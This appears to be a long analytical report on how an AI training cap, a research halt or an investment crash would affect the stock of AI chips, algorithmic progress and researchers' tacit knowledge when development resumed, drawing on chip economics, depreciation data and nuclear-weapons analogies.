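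The argument dates from 2023 and cites that year's shortage of AI chips as evidence. If manufacturers were too cautious to meet demand during a boom, they would presumably be even more cautious after their biggest customers cut back.

Critics explained the shortage differently. Factories take time to build, so chipmakers may have been producing as much as they could. Nvidia also had little competition, and a monopolist can earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price. In either case, other buyers were waiting, so a drop in training orders would have shortened the queue without reducing output much.

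Conditions in 2026 mostly support the critics' view, at least over a year or two. Rents have risen, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. But production can still grow. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers, which supports the critics' prediction that Nvidia's near-monopoly would not last.

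In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centres. The remaining $8.2 billion, from games and everything else, would not have covered its operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Another reply, that Nvidia is a video game company and would carry on without the AI labs, is therefore out of date.

But those expenses, which include chip research, are small compared with revenue from AI. If Nvidia lost half its revenue, it would take in about as much as it did a year earlier, when revenue was $57.0 billion and operating expenses were $5.8 billion. At its current gross margin, revenue could fall by almost 90 percent and gross profit would still cover operating expenses. Nvidia could therefore afford to keep designing chips through a severe slump, though it might choose not to. Its suppliers might be more exposed, because they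 have to pay for factories years before the chips sell.

The critics also expected existing commitments to delay any cut in hardware research by a few years. Nvidia's commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about 13 times its cost of goods sold that quarter. Suppliers with such orders would have reason to keep producing well into a pause, unless Nvidia cancelled or renegotiated them.

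### How much of the demand comes from training

The best reply to the demand argument is that most AI chips are not used to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The median estimates total about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. About 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide, assuming chips take three months to install, so the five developers used less than 40 percent. The rest ran smaller companies' models, social media recommendation systems, image generators and other software.

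In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development, including training, and about half for serving customers. Anthropic used a larger share for research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference.

Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that companies never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller companies in China, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent.

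If all five leading developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, their research and training would use about 19 percent of the world's AI compute, and their final training runs about 2 percent. These figures are rough because they combine different years and treat shares of spending as shares of compute. The research share has probably fallen since. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) reports Positron AI's estimate that inference now makes up two-thirds of AI workloads. Positron sells inference servers, so it has an interest in a high estimate. *Full speed ahead* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Amazon's Peter DeSantis, who also expects most compute to serve inference. Nvidia doesn't report sales for training and inference separately.

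However, training may matter more to chip demand than current use suggests. Companies order chips for the models they expect to have in two years, and customers may want less computing if those models are never built.

### What a cap, a research halt and a crash would do

A cap on the largest training runs would directly affect only about 2 percent of the compute in use, and other buyers would quickly replace the lost demand, so chips would probably keep improving at close to the present rate. One critic thought such a cap would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place, which looks about right for hardware. Companies below the cap might even buy more chips, since they could catch up while the leaders were held at the cap.

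A full research halt would free much more compute, about a fifth of the world's supply from the five leading developers alone, which they could use to serve customers. A company like OpenAI would immediately have roughly twice as much compute for inference, a gain equal to about six months of growth at its recent pace. New chip orders might dip while customers absorbed the extra capacity.

After that, chip sales would depend on whether people kept finding new uses for models that no longer improved. If they did, chips would improve almost as fast as under a cap. If sales levelled off, the gain over three years would be between 1.8 and 3.3 times, probably near the top of that range because the next generations are already in development. A longer halt would give falling investment more time to slow chip improvement, and a halt that also stopped chip production would remove most of the gain.

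Either kind of halt could also change what chipmakers design. Without large training runs to supply, they would have more reason to build machines for inference, like Positron's low-power servers with ordinary memory. Such machines would be less useful for a big training run afterwards, but they would still help, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, consists largely of inference.

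An investment crash would do the most damage to chip progress, because it would cut spending on both training and inference. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and, according to Epoch AI, takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its customers can leave at any time, and Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its cloud commitments would squeeze its margins if demand slowed.

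Chips could get cheaper in a crash even as technical progress slowed. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so on average it charges four times what its products cost to make. If competition for scarce customers pushed the margin down to 50 percent, it would charge twice the cost, and the same chip would sell for half as much. That gain in price-performance normally takes 1.7 years. But it would happen only once, and if suppliers had cancelled new factories, later generations would come more slowly and in smaller numbers. A developer who still had money after a crash could buy existing chips cheaply but might wait longer for better ones.

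## What happens to idle chips and data centres

After an interruption, developers would have new chips as well as the hardware they had already installed when it began. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The share that could still train a model after a halt of several years depends on how many chips fail and whether their owners keep paying to run them.

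### Three meanings of depreciation

In arguments about how long AI chips last, "depreciation" can mean three things. A chip can physically fail beyond repair. It can become economically obsolete, when a newer chip does the same work for less power and money. And its owner can write off the purchase price over an assumed useful life, which is only bookkeeping. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Writing it off over four years adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses. Writing it off over eight years adds only $5,000 a year, which raises reported profits even though only the assumed life has changed.

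Only physical failure destroys training capacity. A chip that is obsolete or has been written down to zero still does as many operations per second as it did when new. Obsolescence matters because it affects whether the owner keeps the chip powered and repaired. An owner who removes an old chip to free its power supply for a better one gains computing capacity. Obsolescence reduces capacity only if the owner switches the chip off and doesn't replace it.

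### How often chips fail

One common estimate, which *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) attributes to the data scientist David Bader, is that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the number to Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and GPU memory faults another 72, equivalent to about nine interruptions a year for every hundred chips. Not all of these were permanent failures, because a restart gets the same chip working again after most memory errors.

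Far fewer chips need replacing. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its engineers replaced four of 448 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2020, in 895 days, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4 and 0.8 percent a year. Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time, so a frontier cluster might wear its chips out faster. According to Zeoli, Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 of Nvidia's older V100s at over 80 percent utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4 percent of them ever had a double-bit error, a serious kind of memory fault.

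The worst record comes from Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, whose GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, therefore assumes that 30 percent of the world's compute wears out each year. Poor cooling explains much of Titan's record, as *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* points out. More than 95 percent of the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air entered, survived for three years.

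Chips that survive still need a lot of maintenance. Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors, or one every 1.4 hours across the system. In one case, engineers needed 23 hours to get a machine back into service. Larger clusters have more interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. A cluster whose owner laid off the maintenance staff would therefore lose working capacity much faster than the replacement rates suggest, though repairs could restore most of it. These figures come from machines in regular use, so they are only a rough guide to chips that sit switched off for years.

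### When an owner switches off a working chip

Fortune (2026) defines an asset as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, its running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it. That is the right test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but an owner deciding whether to keep one running has already spent the purchase price and need only cover the running cost. Zeoli estimates the running cost of an A100 at about $0.41 an hour, of which $0.05 pays for electricity and $0.36 for space in a data centre. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and by September 2026 the going rate was between $1.02 and $1.58. Even the lowest of these rates could fall by another 60 percent before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

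H100 rental prices fell steeply for two years and then recovered. The table combines figures from Zeoli, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
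| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |

Different kinds of price aren't directly comparable. In the October week when customers paid $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53. But among one-year contracts alone, prices rose almost 40 percent in five months. Until late 2025, most people in the industry expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal to surging demand for running models and to higher memory prices, which made new servers expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon installations.

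The shortage did less to support rents for the oldest chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median advertised rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

An owner may also retire a chip that still makes money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that the owner of a data centre with limited power compares what an old chip earns per kilowatt with what a new one would earn. During a halt, owners could retire chips for this reason only if new ones kept arriving, and each replacement would add computing capacity.

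Frontier developers move on to new chips sooner than other users do. Epoch AI looked at the five chip designs since the V100 that have dropped out of frontier training. The median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. A design that was a year old at the start of a three-year halt would be near the end of its usual time at the frontier when training resumed. But developers gave up those designs because they could get better ones. If a halt had stopped chip production too, the old design might still be among the best available.

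### The dispute over useful lives in company accounts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft used to write off their servers over three or four years, but by 2024 all three had moved to six, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon shortened this to five years for some of its equipment from January 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The company's stated reason, quoted in Clapham's *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (2025), was a faster pace of technology development. Meta instead extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which Hudson Labs reports cut its depreciation expense by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

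The investor Michael Burry argues that these useful lives are too long and that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Princeton CITP made a similar case in December 2025, when H100 rents were still low, arguing that too few companies could buy and run used chips to support their prices.

Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, according to an Alpine Macro analysis reported by Fortune (2025). Alpine Macro also argued that a company serving customers can often use a larger number of old chips in place of the latest ones. Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, according to Zeoli.

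The rise in rents has weakened Burry's case, but Duprey (2026) warns in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Nvidia's next generation of chips could end the shortage and reduce demand for older ones. Zeoli accepts the six-year life but objects to charging the same depreciation each year, because an H100 bought in 2023 earns half of its six-year earnings in the first two years.

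If Burry is right, the companies buying most of the chips are less profitable than they appear, and investors who came to agree with him might stop paying for new chips. This would not change how much existing compute survives a halt, since old GPUs could stay in commercial use even if his argument is correct.

### The stock after a three-year halt

Failure rates and production together determine how much compute exists when a halt ends:

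stock next year = (1 − δ) × stock this year + additions

Here δ is the share of the stock that fails each year, and additions are the compute in newly installed chips. If the stock is 100 when the halt begins, δ is 10 percent and no new chips arrive, then 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent of the old stock, remains after three years. The 10 percent rate is a deliberately high assumption, more than ten times the replacement rates on Delta.

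If production continues, the calculation must also include new chips. If the stock tripled in the year before the halt, as it did in 2025, it rose from 33 to 100 while losing 10 percent of the original 33, so additions came to 70. During the halt, additions might stay at 70 a year or keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured. The table assumes that chips don't fail in the year they arrive.

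| Chip production during the halt | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Continues at the old level | 100 | 160 | 214 | 263 |
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 100 | 265 | 676 | 1,702 |

The assumed annual failure rate matters a lot if production stops. At Delta's rate of 0.8 percent for H100s, 98 percent of the stock would survive for three years, compared with only 34 percent at *GATE*'s rate of 30 percent. If production kept growing, the final stocks would be about 1,720 and 1,660, because nearly all the chips would be new.

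In Gan's model, a lab left with 73 percent of its compute would restart its research at about 85 percent of its old speed (the square root of 0.73). The delay would keep growing past three years until new chips replaced the lost compute.

### Why few chips would sit idle under a cap

An idle chip still costs money. At Zeoli's figure of $0.36 an hour, space for one A100 costs about $3,150 a year, so a company with 100,000 idle A100s would spend about $315 million a year before paying for electricity. Under a cap on large training runs, the company could use the chips to serve customers or rent them to someone who would.

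Companies already transfer compute without moving hardware, by renting it to one another. In 2026, Elon Musk's xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year and reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google.

The compute freed by a full research halt would probably lower rents, but owners would switch chips off only after a large fall. If an H100 costs about as much to run as an A100, as Zeoli assumes, its rent could drop by 85 percent from the October level before that happened. Demand may also absorb much of the extra supply. Nvidia's finance chief said in August 2026 that cloud companies were using all of its chips, and expected supply to limit sales until early 2028. Nvidia benefits from giving that impression, but the rise in rents supports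 it.

The hardware overhang under a cap would therefore consist mostly of chips already in use, many of them under contract to customers. SemiAnalysis reports H100 contracts that run through 2028, and Zeoli mentions an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. A developer would have to wait for such contracts to end or buy the customers out before moving the chips back to training.

### What would be different after a crash

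A crash would reduce demand for inference as well as training, so owners would have no obvious alternative use for their chips. Companies would also cancel planned sites, which would slow the growth of the chip stock but leave installed chips intact.

Some of this spending would be hard to escape. The rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), counts hundreds of billions of dollars in future data-centre leases. American leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but newer ones often have shorter, renewable terms to match the useful life of the hardware. A tenant in trouble could leave sooner under such a lease, and the landlord would then have an empty building.

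A company that stopped paying for space and power would lose the use of its working chips until it, a lender or a new owner settled the bills. Switching the chips off would save little by itself, because electricity is only about an eighth of Zeoli's running cost. It would save nothing if the power contract also required payment for unused electricity.

Many owners would then want to sell, and Princeton CITP's argument about used chips applies better to a crash than it did to the boom. A buyer needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and the companies that have all of these would mostly be trying to sell chips themselves. Prices could fall far below what the chips would earn once demand recovered.

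Few owners would sell chips one by one. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) notes that operators rarely move an installed rack, and that loan agreements bar three GPU rental companies (CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale) from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Lenders or buyers would more likely take over whole data centres with the chips in place. Large clusters might therefore stay intact and become cheaper to use, since a new owner who had paid little could charge low rents and still make a profit.

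Idle chips would not stay useful for as long as the unused fibre left over from the dot-com crash did. Microsoft's cloud service retired its V100 chips in September 2025, although they still worked. The V100 had been released eight years earlier, and Nvidia's main programming software had dropped support for it a month before.

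## Whether better algorithms accumulate during a halt

Training methods don't wear out, so any that researchers discover during a halt will still work when it ends. How much they discover depends on how fast they normally find better methods and whether they can keep finding them without large training runs.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. This measure includes gains from better data, which may account for most of the progress, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

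Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods, so researchers have to compare models that differ in both age and size, and use statistics to separate the two effects. The results depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

Older estimates of algorithmic progress mostly fall between threefold and fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to pretrain a model, the stage in which it first learns to predict text, to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about fourfold, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold. More recently, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) placed many models and tests on a common scale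 and produced a higher estimate of about sixfold a year.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. It found that, counting the stages after pretraining, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. One reader of the LessWrong version objected that this result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

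Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over a three-year halt:

| Estimate | Gain per year | After three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 27× |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4× | 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, common scale | 6× | 216× |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16–60× | 4,100–216,000× |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. A cap of 10^26 operations at the start of 2026 would therefore have allowed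 most of that year's Claude models, though another user in the thread points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

### Whether the research needs large training runs

If researchers can find and test better methods on small models, a cap on large runs will barely slow them down. The best evidence that they can't comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), which tried to trace the gains made between 2012 and 2023. Earlier work had put the total at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern model to measure each one's contribution. With other researchers' measurements included, the total was less than 100-fold.

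They then trained several designs at a range of sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as compute increased. Extrapolating to frontier size raised the total gain to about 7,000-fold, and the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounted for most of it. Someone who could only run small experiments would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value.

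Small models have also improved more slowly than the usual estimates imply. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed for the same test results 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year.

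Patel and Han think model research has contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. Training can become unstable as models grow, and clusters can run out of memory or spend too long moving data. Solving these problems does little for a small model that doesn't have them. After a long cap, developers might have many methods that work well on small models but would still have to find out what goes wrong on large ones.

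There is also good evidence that research could continue under a cap. A 44-fold gain on small models is still large, and a single H100 can do 10^19 operations in about seven hours at typical efficiency. No plausible limit on compute would prevent experiments of that size. Most of the gain came from better ways of collecting and filtering data, which researchers can compare with little compute. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps large models less.

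Much recent progress has also come after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to reason and complete tasks. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights (the numbers learned in training). Ivanov held the quality of pretraining constant using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The models still improved by 6.9 points a year on an index of capabilities, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress might therefore have continued if pretraining had stopped improving. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed frontier models. Some open models may also have improved by learning from the outputs of closed models, which would themselves stop improving during a halt.

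Kaplan's figures help reconcile the two sides. The runs that produce most Claude models are smaller than outsiders thought, yet Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer can need an enormous amount of compute for experiments even if no single experiment is enormous. At October 2026 rents, the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025 would buy roughly 20 runs of 10^26 operations. A cap on the size of single runs would leave most of that budget available for smaller experiments, whereas a limit on total research compute would not.

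The more the gains depend on scale, the longer a low cap can work. Suppose the frontier is at 10^26 operations when a law bans runs above 10^24. Models under the cap catch up with that frontier once algorithms have improved 100-fold. This takes 2.6 years if algorithms improve sixfold a year, 4.2 years at threefold, and 7.3 years at the 1.9-fold rate that Patel and Han's results imply. Their experiments probably understate the speed because they leave out everything after pretraining.

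Some of the gains that depend on scale would also show up only after the cap ended. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates why with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so algorithms seem to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company had used its new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain with the size of runs held constant is only 2.5-fold.

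Davidson is writing about an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but a cap also holds the size of training runs constant. Researchers under a cap would get the 2.5-fold gain, and the rest of the gain would come when developers scaled up. Davidson thinks the gap is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. It could be larger if a cap lasted several years.

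### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now help find better methods. After eleven weeks of reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR staff are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and they attribute roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If compute kept growing at its old rate while the overall rate of progress doubled, the contribution of algorithms must have more than doubled.

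The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted evidence, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

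Two other datasets point in the same direction. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of that perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration, because perplexity falls with more compute as well as with better methods.

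A halt would stop models from getting better at research, but companies could still run more copies of them. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling each year, it could run 27 times as many copies of the same model after three years, and more if engineers got the model to run on less compute. If a cap were imposed now, research would already be moving at about twice its old speed, and a growing number of AI copies working on it could speed it up further.

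More copies of a model can speed up research only so far, though, because each one needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. Forethought's comparison with manufacturing put the limit at about six times the 2025 speed if the stock of chips is fixed. A million copies also might not find an idea that is beyond any one of them. They would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many options and measuring the results. Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said many past improvements in training data look like this kind of work. Training data might therefore improve quickly during a halt even if nobody finds a successor to the Transformer.

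AI models that can do research also make a research ban harder to enforce. Even if companies spent all their compute on serving customers, as Lifland and colleagues suggested, a customer could ask an existing model to design a better training method and then test it on rented chips. To prevent this, developers would have to block such requests. Even then, people could make the same requests to freely downloadable models.

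### Three stocks of methods

The algorithmic overhang at the end of a halt could include methods that companies already use on small models, methods that researchers have discovered but are not allowed to apply at the frontier, and methods that nobody has looked for. The table shows how each would affect a restart after a three-year halt, assuming that algorithms improve sixfold a year wherever research is allowed, that the gains carry over to large models, and that research runs at twice its old speed after a complete ban.

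| Stock of methods | Rule that leaves it behind | Algorithmic gain for frontier models | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use on small models | Cap on large runs | Up to 216× after one large training run | A limit on total research compute |
| Discovered but banned | Ban on using new methods, with research allowed | Up to 216×, some of it almost at once | A ban on the research itself |
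| Never looked for | Ban on all capability research | None at first, 36× after a year | A limit on research compute after the restart |

Companies working under a cap would put each new method into the small models they train and sell. The public and regulators would see part of the progress as it happened, and developers would come out of the halt with recipes they knew how to use. They could often predict how a recipe would perform on a larger run by extending the trend across smaller ones. The surprises would come from methods whose benefits depend on scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text, saves only about 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers under a cap might dismiss such a method, or keep it without knowing how much it would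 help in larger runs.

An investment crash would produce the same kind of methods, since nobody would forbid research. Companies would cut their experiments, but university researchers and smaller firms could keep publishing, and falling rental prices for computing would make small runs cheaper. A chip shortage would help small experiments less, because everyone would be competing for the same machines.

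Methods that researchers have found but are not allowed to use could produce a much faster jump. Plan A, the international agreement proposed by Lifland and colleagues, would deliberately build up a stock of such methods. Companies could look for new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a country or company that broke the agreement could gain a large advantage almost instantly by applying all the banned methods.

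"Almost instantly" is plausible for better reinforcement learning or better ways of organising a team of agents, because a developer can add these to an existing model. A new architecture would need a full training run first, and some methods would fail when first used on a large model. But the compute would already be in place, because Plan A lets frontier models keep growing with the permitted methods. Secrecy would reduce the number of people able to use the accumulated methods, but it would give those who held the secrets an advantage over everyone else. Methods are also hard to keep secret. Forethought expects software progress to leak to covert projects more readily than hardware, and suggests favouring algorithms that work only with large amounts of compute, which small covert projects don't have.

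A complete research ban avoids both problems if governments can enforce it. On the day it ends, developers have no new methods to apply and have to resume their old research. They would search faster than before because they would have more chips for experiments and could run more copies of their AI assistants. At twice the old speed, a sixfold yearly gain becomes 36-fold, so finding three years' worth of methods takes 18 months. No ban can remove the undiscovered methods, but a government could slow the search for them by limiting how much compute developers return to research.

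Even a strict ban would let some research through, and Gan's equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. With no research at all, a 12-month pause at the start leaves 5.2 months of delay. If small experiments continue on a tenth of the usual research compute, with AI assistants no better than when the pause began, research runs at about a third of its normal speed during the pause. The remaining delay then falls to about four months, assuming developers can use the results as soon as the pause ends.

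## Loss of researchers and practical know-how in a long halt

During a long halt, researchers find other work, and the papers and code they leave behind are harder to use without them. Gan's model, in which a 12-month pause at the start leaves 5.2 months of delay, assumes that the lab keeps all its staff and skills. If the lab instead worked at half speed for its first six months back, while it hired and retrained people, the same equation would give a delay of 7.0 months. How large a loss to expect depends on how much of the skill of building frontier models was never written down.

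### How skills disappear

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and have not fully written down, often because they can't. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi and describes how Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins thinks at least some of the delay came from the Western scientists not knowing the knack of the measurement.

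A halt erodes this kind of knowledge gradually. Some people leave when the interesting work stops, and managers move others to new projects, so the engineer who chose a setting no longer works with the one who saw what happened when somebody changed it. Newcomers have no live project to learn on. Eventually the remaining experts forget details or retire, and whoever restarts the work has the instructions but not the reasons behind them, and may not know that a particular choice mattered.

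### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The best-known study of this problem is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, the weapons would have been uninvented in an important but limited sense, and building them again would partly mean reinventing them. A later version of the study, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, suggests that this might take a gap of about two generations.

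MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence partly from interviews with nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but these left out some of the physics, and designers counted a prediction as good if it came within 25 percent of the measured explosive yield. They relied on judgement to decide when to trust the programs. One designer tried to put that judgement into a classified textbook but gave up. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the United States had only about 50 good ones in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the interviewees had a motive to stress their own importance, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing.

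The Soviet and British bomb projects provide a check on what the designers said. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain took five, even though some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. In 1944 the British had planned for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors, and by 1952 they had more than 5,000. Both countries spent much of the time producing plutonium, so missing skill doesn't account for all of the delay. The first test by every new nuclear state also seems to have worked, which is evidence against the view that written knowledge counts for little.

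MacKenzie and Spinardi give other reasons for caution. Anyone who restarted would know that the task was possible, and could hire people with related skills from nuclear power or conventional explosives. A country content with a crude weapon might also need less skill. South Africa took short cuts of this kind to some extent, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

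A shorter interruption in the same field looks more like a cap on training runs. From 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years but continued design and computer modelling. Veterans told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs too readily, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many existing weapons. Researchers who spent several years under a cap, predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones, could become overconfident in the same way, because they could not check their predictions at full scale until the cap ended.

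### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. Production of the original W76s ended in 1989, and the government later dismantled the factory that made Fogbank, keeping only a small pilot plant. In 2000 it decided to make the material again to extend the warheads' lives. By then almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left, and they had kept few records, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

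Engineers used the remaining records to rebuild the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons, but the new material did not work properly because it was too pure. The original had contained an essential impurity that nobody had written down, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which cites a Los Alamos article. The process was not approved again until 2008, after eight years of work to recover from an 11-year gap.

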